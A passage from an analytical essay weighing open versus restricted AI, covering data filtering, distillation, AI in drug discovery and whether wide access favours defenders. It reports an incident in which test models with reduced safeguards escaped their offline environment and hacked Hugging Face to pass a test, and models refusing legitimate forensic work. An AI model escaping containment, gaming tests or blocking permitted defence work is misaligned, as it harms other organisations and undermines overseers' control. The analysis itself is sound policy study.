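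This may matter less than it seems, because a person who already has the right document can read it and may not need an AI to repeat it. Finding the right document also takes knowledge. Human experts search better than novices, and gaps in a model's knowledge might slow it down considerably even when it can use the internet. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has tested whether a large model with such gaps searches as well as one without them.

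Both points depend on the model being fairly limited. A small model can answer a question about a page it is given. A stronger one could decide which papers to read, learn the background, notice where two papers disagree, and work out which is right. It might not even need the papers, since Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer facts that their training text only implies. A superintelligence would by definition outdo the best humans in scientific creativity, so it could presumably rediscover what human scientists have discovered.

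A developer could try to stop a model from working out the dangerous facts left out of its training data by leaving out the foundations as well. But those foundations are genetics, chemistry and the study of cells, and an AI that knew none of them would be useless for curing disease. People who want a superintelligence for medicine want it to find treatments that no training document describes. If it can do that from general biology, it can probably work out dangerous facts the same way. If it can't, the gap in its knowledge may last, but it will be much less useful than they hoped.

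One result points the other way. Maiwald and colleagues had guessed that larger models would need fewer examples to regain what they lacked, but found that they needed more, because they had further to catch up. Those models can only fill in missing parts of a protein, so this is weak evidence about a system that reads papers or plans experiments.

Data filtering relies on the model's ignorance, so it fails Yudkowsky's condition that friendliness must not depend on limited intelligence or false beliefs. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to give models false beliefs by training them on biology texts that another AI had deliberately filled with errors. This didn't work even on their small models, whose scores on the dangerous topics often went up.

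### Theft, copying and catching up

A company that stores its weights on a server can keep refusing requests, but only those sent to its own copy. Someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals as easily as if the company had published the weights. A stolen copy still lacks any knowledge that was left out of training, which is one reason to filter the training data of closed models as well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could then supply sensitive reference material separately to users it trusts. A government that steals a model will probably keep it to itself to preserve its advantage.

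A developer can distill a stronger model using only its answers, without stealing its weights. Anthropic says, without giving measurements, that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them.

Refusals offer some protection against distillation, because no one can train a new model on answers the original never gives. But harmless answers also demonstrate skill at reasoning and programming. Whoever trains a new model on them can use that skill for other purposes and decide what the new model will refuse. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Sanctions might discourage further attempts, but they can't recall weights that a laboratory has already published.

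Other developers can also catch up without copying. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks and warned against generalising from that result. A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had cited estimates of six to twelve months. These estimates used different methods, so they don't prove that the gap has halved, but in all of them it is a year or less.

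Suppose a closed model becomes able to carry out a new kind of cyberattack in January, and its developer makes it refuse. If open models lag by four to seven months, one will be able to carry out the same attack between May and August, so the refusal delays the danger but does not prevent it. The delay may be well worth having if people can repair the vulnerable systems in the meantime, but it achieves much less if the repairs take years. A developer that tests a model privately before releasing it will have a longer lead than these figures suggest.

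A four-month lag could matter much more for a superintelligence, because if AI greatly speeds up its own development, the leader might gain more in those months than in the previous ten years. It might then be able to stop the followers from catching up. In that case, limits on the leading system would last, but only because one developer had acquired power over all the others, the outcome supporters of open access most want to avoid.

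### The three-way conflict

People who favor both open access and restricted use tend to want three things: unrestricted release, so that anyone can run and alter the system; an effective limit on harmful use; and no controller, meaning no company or government with the power to decide what everyone else may do. Current methods can't provide all three for a powerful general system.

Releasing a model's weights openly leaves no one in control of it, but limits on its use then fail. Limits on a hosted model can be enforced, but the model has a controller and users can't alter it. A third option is to publish the weights and restrict something else an attacker needs, such as dangerous data. Maiwald and colleagues think restricting access to such data may be necessary, and their results give some reason for hope, since their models could not easily learn about one family of viruses from the others.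 But somebody then has to guard the data and decide who may see it, so this option also needs a controller. For proteins, the restriction would also come rather late, because most of the relevant data is already public.

The remaining possibility is to give people sealed copies of a model that they can run but not alter. Casper and colleagues discuss two ways to do this. A developer could lock the model to particular secure hardware, which would be expensive and awkward, or encrypt it so that it works without anyone seeing the weights. Such encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, at least a hundred times smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. In the version Casper and colleagues describe, the developer would also have to encrypt every request, so it would still control the model's use.

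A safeguard that survived any alteration to the model would remove the conflict between open access and limits on use. But no safeguard can stop someone with enough money from training a new model. The best possible safeguard would therefore make the published weights useless for gaining the forbidden ability. If R is the cost of restoring that ability and S is the cost of building an equally capable model from scratch, R/S would have to be close to 1.

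It is currently far below that. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations for each parameter and token (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). Restoring its knowledge of viruses took at most 24 exaFLOPs, so R/S was about 0.4%. For *Deep Ignorance*, R/S is about 0.06%, assuming 300 million tokens of retraining are enough to undo the filter. Safeguards would have to become hundreds or even thousands of times more durable without making the model useless for medicine. They would also have to work on a system that can search for the missing knowledge or rediscover it, which neither experiment tested.

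Anthropic mentions a promising line of research called modular training. The developer trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a separate part, then removes that part before release and keeps a complete version for trusted users. This could remove the knowledge more precisely than filtering training documents, but someone else may still be able to add it back.

Even with a perfect safeguard, the developer would have to decide before release what the system must never do. If that decision turned out to be wrong, nobody could correct it in the copies that people already had.

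## Whether curing disease needs a superintelligence

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an AI may also stop it from finding some cures. How much this matters depends on how many cures need a very capable general system. Suleyman thinks focused AI can provide most cures. To judge his claim, it helps to know which parts of making a cure take the most time and what kinds of AI have helped so far.

### Where the time goes

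Researchers first try to find out what causes a disease. They then choose a target, usually a protein whose activity they want to change, and design a molecule that acts on it. Next they test the molecule in cells and animals. Doctors then try it on people, first to check that it is safe (phase 1), then to look for signs that it works (phase 2), and finally in large trials meant to establish whether it works (phase 3). If regulators approve the drug, a company has to manufacture it and health systems have to get it to patients.

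More intelligence saves the most time in finding causes, choosing targets and designing molecules, because much of that work is reading, comparing and calculating. It saves less in the laboratory, where cells grow at their own speed. A trial that measures whether patients live longer has to last until some of them die. Getting treatments to patients often depends more on money and politics than on knowledge. Tuberculosis, for example, still kills more than a million people a year, although cheap antibiotics can usually cure it.

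Developing a drug often takes more than ten years and costs over $2 billion, according to *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, an article about the work of Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI. Insilico's *AI Meets IPF* says the industry takes two and a half to four years on average to get from starting a project to choosing a drug for trials. The company says its AI has cut this to 13 months. Even an AI that did this stage instantly would save at most four years out of ten or more.

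But a better choice of drug saves time later. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If three in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs. More effective drugs also need smaller trials. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to (σ/δ)², where δ is the size of the drug's effect and σ is how much results vary between patients. So a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients to show that it works.

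An AI could therefore help medicine most by predicting what a drug will do in the human body. Nobody knows whether this requires a superintelligence, a better specialised model or just more data about human bodies.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best-documented example of what specialised AI can do. The disease scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify TNIK, a protein that promotes scarring, as a target and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took roughly 18 months to go from discovering the target to nominating a drug for further testing. A phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers found no serious obstacle to continuing.

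*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from patients. Doctors in China randomly assigned 71 adults to take a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the trial was meant to test the drug's safety. Patients could generally take it safely, although there were rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

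Most of the attention went to forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath. AJMC, a medical news site, reported that this rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in those who took the placebo. The rise is encouraging because the disease normally makes breathing steadily worse.

However, each group had only about 18 patients. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, was 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference of 118.7 ml between the groups, with an interval from about −11 to 248 ml. That range includes zero, so by the usual standard chance could explain the difference. Testing three doses also made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance.

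Other measurements from the trial were mixed. Blood levels of several substances associated with scarring fell, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, and patients on 60 mg reported less trouble with coughing. But quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, and the investigators asked for longer trials with more patients from more countries. Drug Discovery News reported that Insilico was planning a phase 3 trial.

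When the company published the phase 2a results in 2025, it acknowledged that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet completed clinical testing. That December, the Japanese company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its discoverers had used machine learning alongside simulations of molecular physics, and had worked on a target that other companies already knew well. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug depends on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to qualify.

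Neither drug needed an AI that could hold a conversation, let alone a superintelligence. But they don't prove that specialised AI can handle the hardest diseases. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* concludes from rentosertib only that AI can help to choose a target and improve a molecule when the target is well understood. For many diseases, including most forms of dementia, scientists still disagree about what to target.

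### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Suleyman's main example of progress towards a "medical superintelligence" is MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients. It could help more people get the right treatment, but it doesn't invent new ones.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a few sentences about a patient. The system could then ask questions and order tests, and had to decide when it knew enough to diagnose. One language model held the full case file and supplied the answers, and another judged the final diagnosis. At its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO was right 85.5% of the time, while a group of 21 doctors averaged 19.9%.

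The doctors worked under unusual conditions. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists, who in practice might have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, since the published cases contain the answers. The doctors also saw only the 56 most recent cases. They averaged about 20% and the best one got 41%, although Suleyman wrote that human doctors "max out at about 20%".

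The cases were also chosen to be difficult and instructive, and none of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a rare disease, and a system wrongly suspects it in 5% of the others. It would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case, and every false alarm could lead to expensive or painful tests.

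MAI-DxO is still impressive, but much of its accuracy comes from a general-purpose model. Microsoft's software makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the panel's work. The best results came from using OpenAI's o3 in every role, and o3 scored 78.6% without Microsoft's software. At its most accurate setting, the panel added about seven percentage points. At a cheaper setting, it did slightly better than o3 alone and cut the cost of tests from $7,850 to about $2,400 per patient.

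Suleyman calls this work a "narrower form of domain specific superintelligence". The description fits MAI-DxO's task, but the model inside it, o3, can also write software and discuss politics. Nori and colleagues attribute the high scores to breadth, saying that the best language models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. They designed the panel to work with models from different companies, so a hospital could replace o3 with a stronger general model. The hospital might then get better diagnoses, but it would also rely on a model with more dangerous abilities.

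Suleyman could reply that MAI-DxO can only ask questions, order tests and name a disease. That is a protection, but it comes from limiting the system's permissions, which would work equally well for a general AI in any other job. Microsoft might be able to train a smaller model that knows only medicine and performs just as well. Until it does, MAI-DxO is better evidence that medicine benefits from general AI than that medicine doesn't need it.

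But it isn't evidence that medicine needs a superintelligence, because o3 was far from being one. In an article for UTS, Michael Davis asked what makes Suleyman's medical AI superintelligent rather than just very fast at some things.

### Claude and the enzyme

Biologists are also starting to use general models to run parts of their research. Fortune (2026) reported on Anthropic's partnerships with two research institutes, where AI agents are meant to take over analysis and coordination that slow scientists down. Anthropic's Jonah Cool contrasted this with AlphaFold, which solved one well-defined problem. Anthropic has also described Biomni, a Stanford University system in which a general agent chooses among hundreds of specialised databases and programs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets with little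 human help. More than 20% of the designs worked, but the success rate ranged from 0% to 90% across targets.

Anthropic made a larger claim in September 2026, when *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found a previously unknown biological system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bacteria use CRISPR to defend against viruses, and scientists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. Biologists first noticed it as a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

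Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours on the search, picking out 3,500 enzymes and then narrowing these down to 20. One agent noticed an unusual series of repeats beside the gene for one of them, in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs look for features people have specified in advance, so they can miss a pattern nobody expected. In later experiments, the researchers found that the repeats are highly active when one such virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

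Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had already found the same thing. He said in NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* that the group had been studying the system for years. The group had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre had used his private account for unpublished analyses and drafts of his dissertation. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he told CNN that information about the group's work might have ended up in the model's training, or that Anthropic's search might have relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the company suggested. He thought the second explanation more likely, and said he could not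 show that Anthropic took his work.

Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations. According to NDTV, the company also acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. No public evidence shows that Mestre's files reached the model. Two groups can easily find the same pattern in the same public data.

Who was first matters less to the question of whether medicine needs superintelligence. If Mestre is right, people had already done this without an autonomous AI, though he used Claude extensively in his research. If Anthropic is right, Claude took 21 hours to do an analysis that the company says would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. The 950 agents could have worked up to 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University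 of Texas at Austin, thinks AI is good at finding a needle in a haystack when experts direct it, and he pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Nobody yet knows what the new system does or whether it can edit genes, and finding out requires slow laboratory experiments. In the CNN report that Scripps News carried, Gustavo Sudre, who studies AI and the genetics of the brain at King's College London, said that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

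### Amodei's compressed century

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on long tasks and can run as millions of copies. He imagined it planning and directing experiments as a biologist does, not just finding patterns, so his forecast is about general AI rather than specialised tools.

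Amodei accepts that experiments take time, but he argues that a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that more intelligence could produce such discoveries perhaps ten times as fast. He also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes many patients and a long time to tell whether they do anything.

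The main argument against him is that the slowest steps will limit the overall speed. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose choosing and designing a drug takes four years out of ten. Doing that part instantly makes the whole process only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to fit the whole process, including the trials, into one year.

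Amodei can accept this calculation, since his forecast doesn't require each drug to arrive ten times sooner. Scientists could instead test many more drugs at once and choose them better. But this helps less when one discovery has to wait for another. If each round of experiments and trials takes four years, only two full rounds fit in a decade, however many projects run side by side. Accurate computer models of the body might replace some of these rounds, but researchers would first need experiments to show that the models are accurate.

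The history of CRISPR offers some support to both sides. Scientists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 and turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in 2023. A much more intelligent researcher might have shortened the first 25 years considerably, because for much of that time scientists knew about the repeats but not what they did. Intelligence alone seems less likely to have eliminated most of the last 11 years, which were spent largely on laboratory work and trials.

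So far, AI has made progress where both sides would expect it. Claude has helped search DNA and design proteins, but these results are a long way from reaching patients. Anthropic has had to set up its own laboratory to test Claude's ideas, and is working on ways for AI to operate equipment safely. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, thinks robots are still not close to doing the fiddly experiments that a good student does almost by instinct. This doesn't refute Amodei, because his five to ten years start only when powerful AI arrives, and current models don't yet clearly meet his definition of it.

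If he is right, a rule that permits only specialised AI would delay many cures. If the slowest steps limit progress instead, the rule would cause much less delay, because even a superintelligence would have to wait for the trials. Current evidence supports an intermediate position for the next few years, in which general AI speeds up research but people and laboratories still limit how quickly it produces treatments.

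### What a delay costs

Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if a superintelligence would greatly reduce the death rate, building it a year later could lead to tens of millions more deaths. Trials of new treatments might postpone the benefits, but building the superintelligence a year later would still delay them by another year.

This is a much stronger objection to a long ban than to keeping research secret, because a ban could last for decades. Bostrom expects a bit more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, so he gives this consideration relatively little weight when he compares open and closed research.

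The deaths that a delay would allow have to be weighed against the chance that a hurried superintelligence kills everyone. Suppose that a superintelligence built today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that otherwise it ends death from disease and ageing. Suppose also that 1% of people die in each year of delay. On a person-affecting view, which here counts only people already alive, a one-year delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 8.5 points. Someone who holds this view could reasonably oppose a long ban unless safety research was making good progress.

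If future people count as much as present ones, a much smaller reduction in risk justifies a delay. Assuming there will be a thousand future people for each person alive today if humanity survives, a one-year delay only has to lower the risk by about 0.0008 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom therefore thinks that someone who cares equally about people at all times should focus on reducing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future. Speed matters more to someone who gives later benefits less weight simply because they come later.

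These figures also assume that people get no new cures while they wait. If more limited AI could prevent four fifths of the same deaths in the meantime, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by only 0.16 percentage points to be worth it for people now alive. Supporters of restricted AI therefore don't have to show that it can cure everything.

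## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Even an AI that only does medicine can help someone who wants to hurt people. Drug designers have to know what is poisonous, and vaccine designers have to know how viruses infect cells. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that can design antibodies against influenza but could also help make a virus better at attaching to human cells.

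Supporters of open access reply that attackers will get powerful AI anyway, and that everyone who needs protection from them should have powerful AI too. This argument may well hold for only some kinds of attack. The best evidence so far comes from chemistry, biology and computer security.

### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery system

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked it to talk about how people might misuse such AI. Its researchers had never thought about this. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina decided to find out by having their system look for toxic molecules, which it normally avoids.

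In 2022, Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues reported that their company's drug-discovery software had produced 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours. These included several known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the work ran on a 2015 Mac. The company had already used the same software to look for medicines that can help people with Alzheimer's disease by acting on the same target as VX. According to Ekins in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the editor and reviewers cut details even after the team had censored itself.

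The team didn't make or test any of the molecules. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the experiment showed how easily somebody could redirect a system built for medicine, but it did not show that the new molecules were toxic. The predictions may be wrong, although a poison has to meet fewer requirements than a drug, which has to help patients without harming them. An attacker would also have to make the substance, store it and get it to the victims. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes have shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of a weapon.

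An attacker may not need new molecules. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, called the result a wake-up call, but noted that it is easier to use what chemists already know about traditional chemical weapons than to develop new ones. The treaty that bans chemical weapons would also cover any new molecule used as a weapon. Experts had feared that 3D printers would let people make weapons equipment at home and evade export controls, but by 2022 this had not happened.

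The 40,000 molecules therefore probably did little to make chemical attacks more likely. They are stronger evidence that a medical purpose does not make a system safe. The program only designed molecules, so it would count as domain-specific under almost any test, yet its owners switched it from medical to harmful use overnight.

### A trial with beginners

Someone who knows what to make still has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do it. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from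 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

The participants used a harmless virus in five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main question was how many would complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

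The trial leaves open the possibility that AI makes a large difference. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

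The group with AI made somewhat more partial progress. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably gave beginners a modest advantage, and a very large one looks unlikely.

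The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both the group with AI and the group without it named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and join the separate steps into one process, which the participants didn't have to do. But the attacker might have years to practise, some training in biology and a much better AI. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good guide to the worst case, and that newer biological AI makes far fewer of the errors that held their participants back.

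Developers are more worried about their 2026 models. In June, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The finding about well-resourced actors is compatible with the trial, because a well-funded group with trained biologists can notice a model's mistakes and use the rest of its advice. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models.

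### Ten actors or a thousand

Even if AI gives each attacker only a little help, wide access may create many more attackers. The earlier comparison between a thousand users and a billion left out what defenders could do. To illustrate the risk defenders would have to reduce, suppose each actor with a dangerous AI has a 0.1% chance a year (an invented figure) of causing a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 1% with ten actors (1 − 0.999^10) and about 63% with a thousand.

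Defences that stopped 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would reduce this yearly risk to about 9.5%, and getting it back down to 1% would require stopping about 99%. So if wide access multiplies the number of actors by a hundred, it also has to make each of them about a hundred times less likely to succeed to keep the risk from rising. This isn't hopeless, since two independent layers of defence that each stop 90% of attempts will together stop 99%.

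The calculation assumes that the actors are independent, so one actor's success doesn't change the odds of anyone else's. Real actors are likely to use the same few models, copy one another's methods and get drawn into the same wars. Suppose that nobody can cause a catastrophe in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth year each actor has a 1% chance. Each actor's average chance is still 0.1% a year, but the average yearly risk of at least one catastrophe from a thousand actors is now about 10% instead of 63%. In the bad years, a thousand actors would cause about ten catastrophes between them.

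Defences may not fail independently. If everyone relies on the same security program, an attacker who finds a way past it can attack everyone. Attackers also learn from failure, so a defence that stops 99% of attempts in its first year may stop far fewer in its fifth.

The other doubtful assumption is that all the actors are equally dangerous. If the first ten are governments and large companies and the next 990 are hospitals and universities, the 990 may add very little risk. But nobody chooses the 990 under open release, and one apocalyptic cult among them could easily be more dangerous than all the hospitals.

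### The attack on Hugging Face

Attackers and defenders both already use AI in computer security, and both sides of the debate can cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and ran them on computers that were supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

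The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the models' roughly 17,600 actions achieved nothing, but the models could try new approaches very quickly, and enough of these worked for the attack to succeed. The models got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread to several internal systems.

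The damage could have been worse. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face noted that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services was set to run only as a simulation. An attacker who wanted to destroy Hugging Face's systems would have run them for real.

Hugging Face's own AI monitoring detected the intrusion. Its staff then had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attacker had done. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers, so the credentials in the records never left the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the AI analysis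 took hours, where the work would usually take days.

At that point, Hugging Face didn't know whose AI had attacked it. It disclosed the incident on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible.

### What each side concludes from it

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the incident the "strongest case yet" that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. The technology companies' letter in favour of open weights made a similar argument. It came out three days after OpenAI's announcement, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI signed it. The Indian Express reported that security researchers had already complained that Anthropic's safeguards kept defenders from asking about almost anything to do with cybersecurity.

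The incident also supports them because the attacking models had closed weights and belonged to one of the companies that people would have to trust if only a few could hold the most powerful AI. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack, but it might have taken away the model Hugging Face used to investigate it.

People who favour restrictions can point to the same attack. An AI with reduced safeguards escaped its test environment and broke into another company without anyone telling it to. If OpenAI had published that model's weights, some of the people who downloaded them would have wanted to do damage. Amodei linked to a news report of the incident in his statement on open weights, and still rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

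Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion than many of its supporters did. It advised defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves. It also said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". If Anthropic had verified Hugging Face's security staff before the attack, it could have solved the immediate problem by giving them a version of its model that refused less.

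GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the records of the attack, even though open models are usually some months behind the best closed ones and OpenAI's research model was probably well ahead of anything Hugging Face could download. Reading such records is easier than discovering a new flaw in well-tested software, so Hugging Face didn't need the best model, only one that would do the work. If that is typical, defenders can do much of their work with slightly older open models, and the case for publishing the newest ones is weaker. Defenders who want to find the flaws in their own software before attackers find them have a better reason to ask for the newest models.

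A single incident can't settle how much good the safeguards do overall. Defenders can complain publicly when a safeguard hinders them, but usually nobody hears about it when one makes an attacker give up. Naam says that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into helping, not from open models. This suggests that safeguards on closed models often fail, and that some attackers value the stronger closed models enough to take the trouble to trick them.

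### Repairing software and protecting people

In software, a defender can repair a flaw once and send the repair to every customer. OpenAI told the makers of Artifactory about the flaw its models had used, and the makers fixed it, so nobody can use it against an updated copy. Developers can also have an AI search their programs for flaws before release. Naam thinks defence therefore has the advantage in the long run.

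But he expects break-ins to get worse first, because attackers adapt faster than defenders do. An attacker can use a new flaw the same day, while a hospital may put off an update for months because it can't risk switching off its equipment. An AI that finds flaws faster therefore helps attackers immediately, but it helps defenders only as fast as they install the repairs. If defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers each week, about 6% are still vulnerable after four weeks, compared with 50% if they repair half every four weeks.

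Defending people against a new virus is slow, partly because nobody can send a repair to every human body. Amodei worries that capable models may soon be able to "quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials", while defending against such viruses would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Companies started work on those vaccines soon after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators in Britain and America did not authorise the first ones until December, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Brackmann and colleagues report that researchers in Switzerland reconstructed the virus in their laboratory only 33 days after the genetic data was published. They were experts working for the public good, but the comparison shows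 that making a virus can be much faster than protecting people from it.

Outbreaks also grow while people prepare. Suppose a virus has infected 100 people and the number doubles every five days. After 100 days, the number would have doubled 20 times, to about 100 million. An AI that designed a perfect vaccine on the first day would do little to reduce that number if testing, manufacturing and delivery still took 100 days.

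However, Amodei's prediction about attackers is only that models "may" be able to do this. Biology is slow for attackers too, and most participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could not complete even a simplified version of the laboratory work. But if better models and automated laboratories removed these difficulties, attackers would probably gain more than defenders, because a single working virus would force defenders to protect billions of people from something they may never have seen before.

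Bostrom made a more general argument of this kind in 2017. He imagined that, as biotechnology matures, it becomes cheap to design an organism that devastates the natural environment, but far too expensive to protect against it. If many independent actors have the technology, one of them will probably release the organism eventually, whether by accident, in a war, in a blackmail attempt or to end the world. Even if biotechnology doesn't turn out this way, drones, nanotechnology or something a superintelligence invents might. Bostrom concluded that it may be better for fewer actors to have advanced AI at first, because they could coordinate more easily.

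His argument applies only if some technology makes mass destruction easy and protection impossible. Nobody knows whether any technology will, and some may favour defenders just as strongly. But if everyone has a superintelligence, just one such technology among all those it can develop would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The number of people who can use AI for defence also differs between fields. Almost every organisation has software to protect, so millions of people could use AI to make their own systems safer. Very few people develop vaccines or track epidemics, and most of them work for companies, universities and governments that an AI developer could identify. Giving everyone an AI that understands dangerous viruses would therefore add relatively few defenders, while helping anyone who wanted to start an epidemic.

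A general model with open weights gives people its abilities in both software security and virology, unless its developer can permanently remove the dangerous biological knowledge. If each field had its own model, it might be sensible to publish the ones for software security and restrict the ones for virology. But releasing a general model that makes software much safer could still be a mistake if it also makes an engineered pandemic slightly more likely, because the worst pandemic could be much worse than the worst computer attack.

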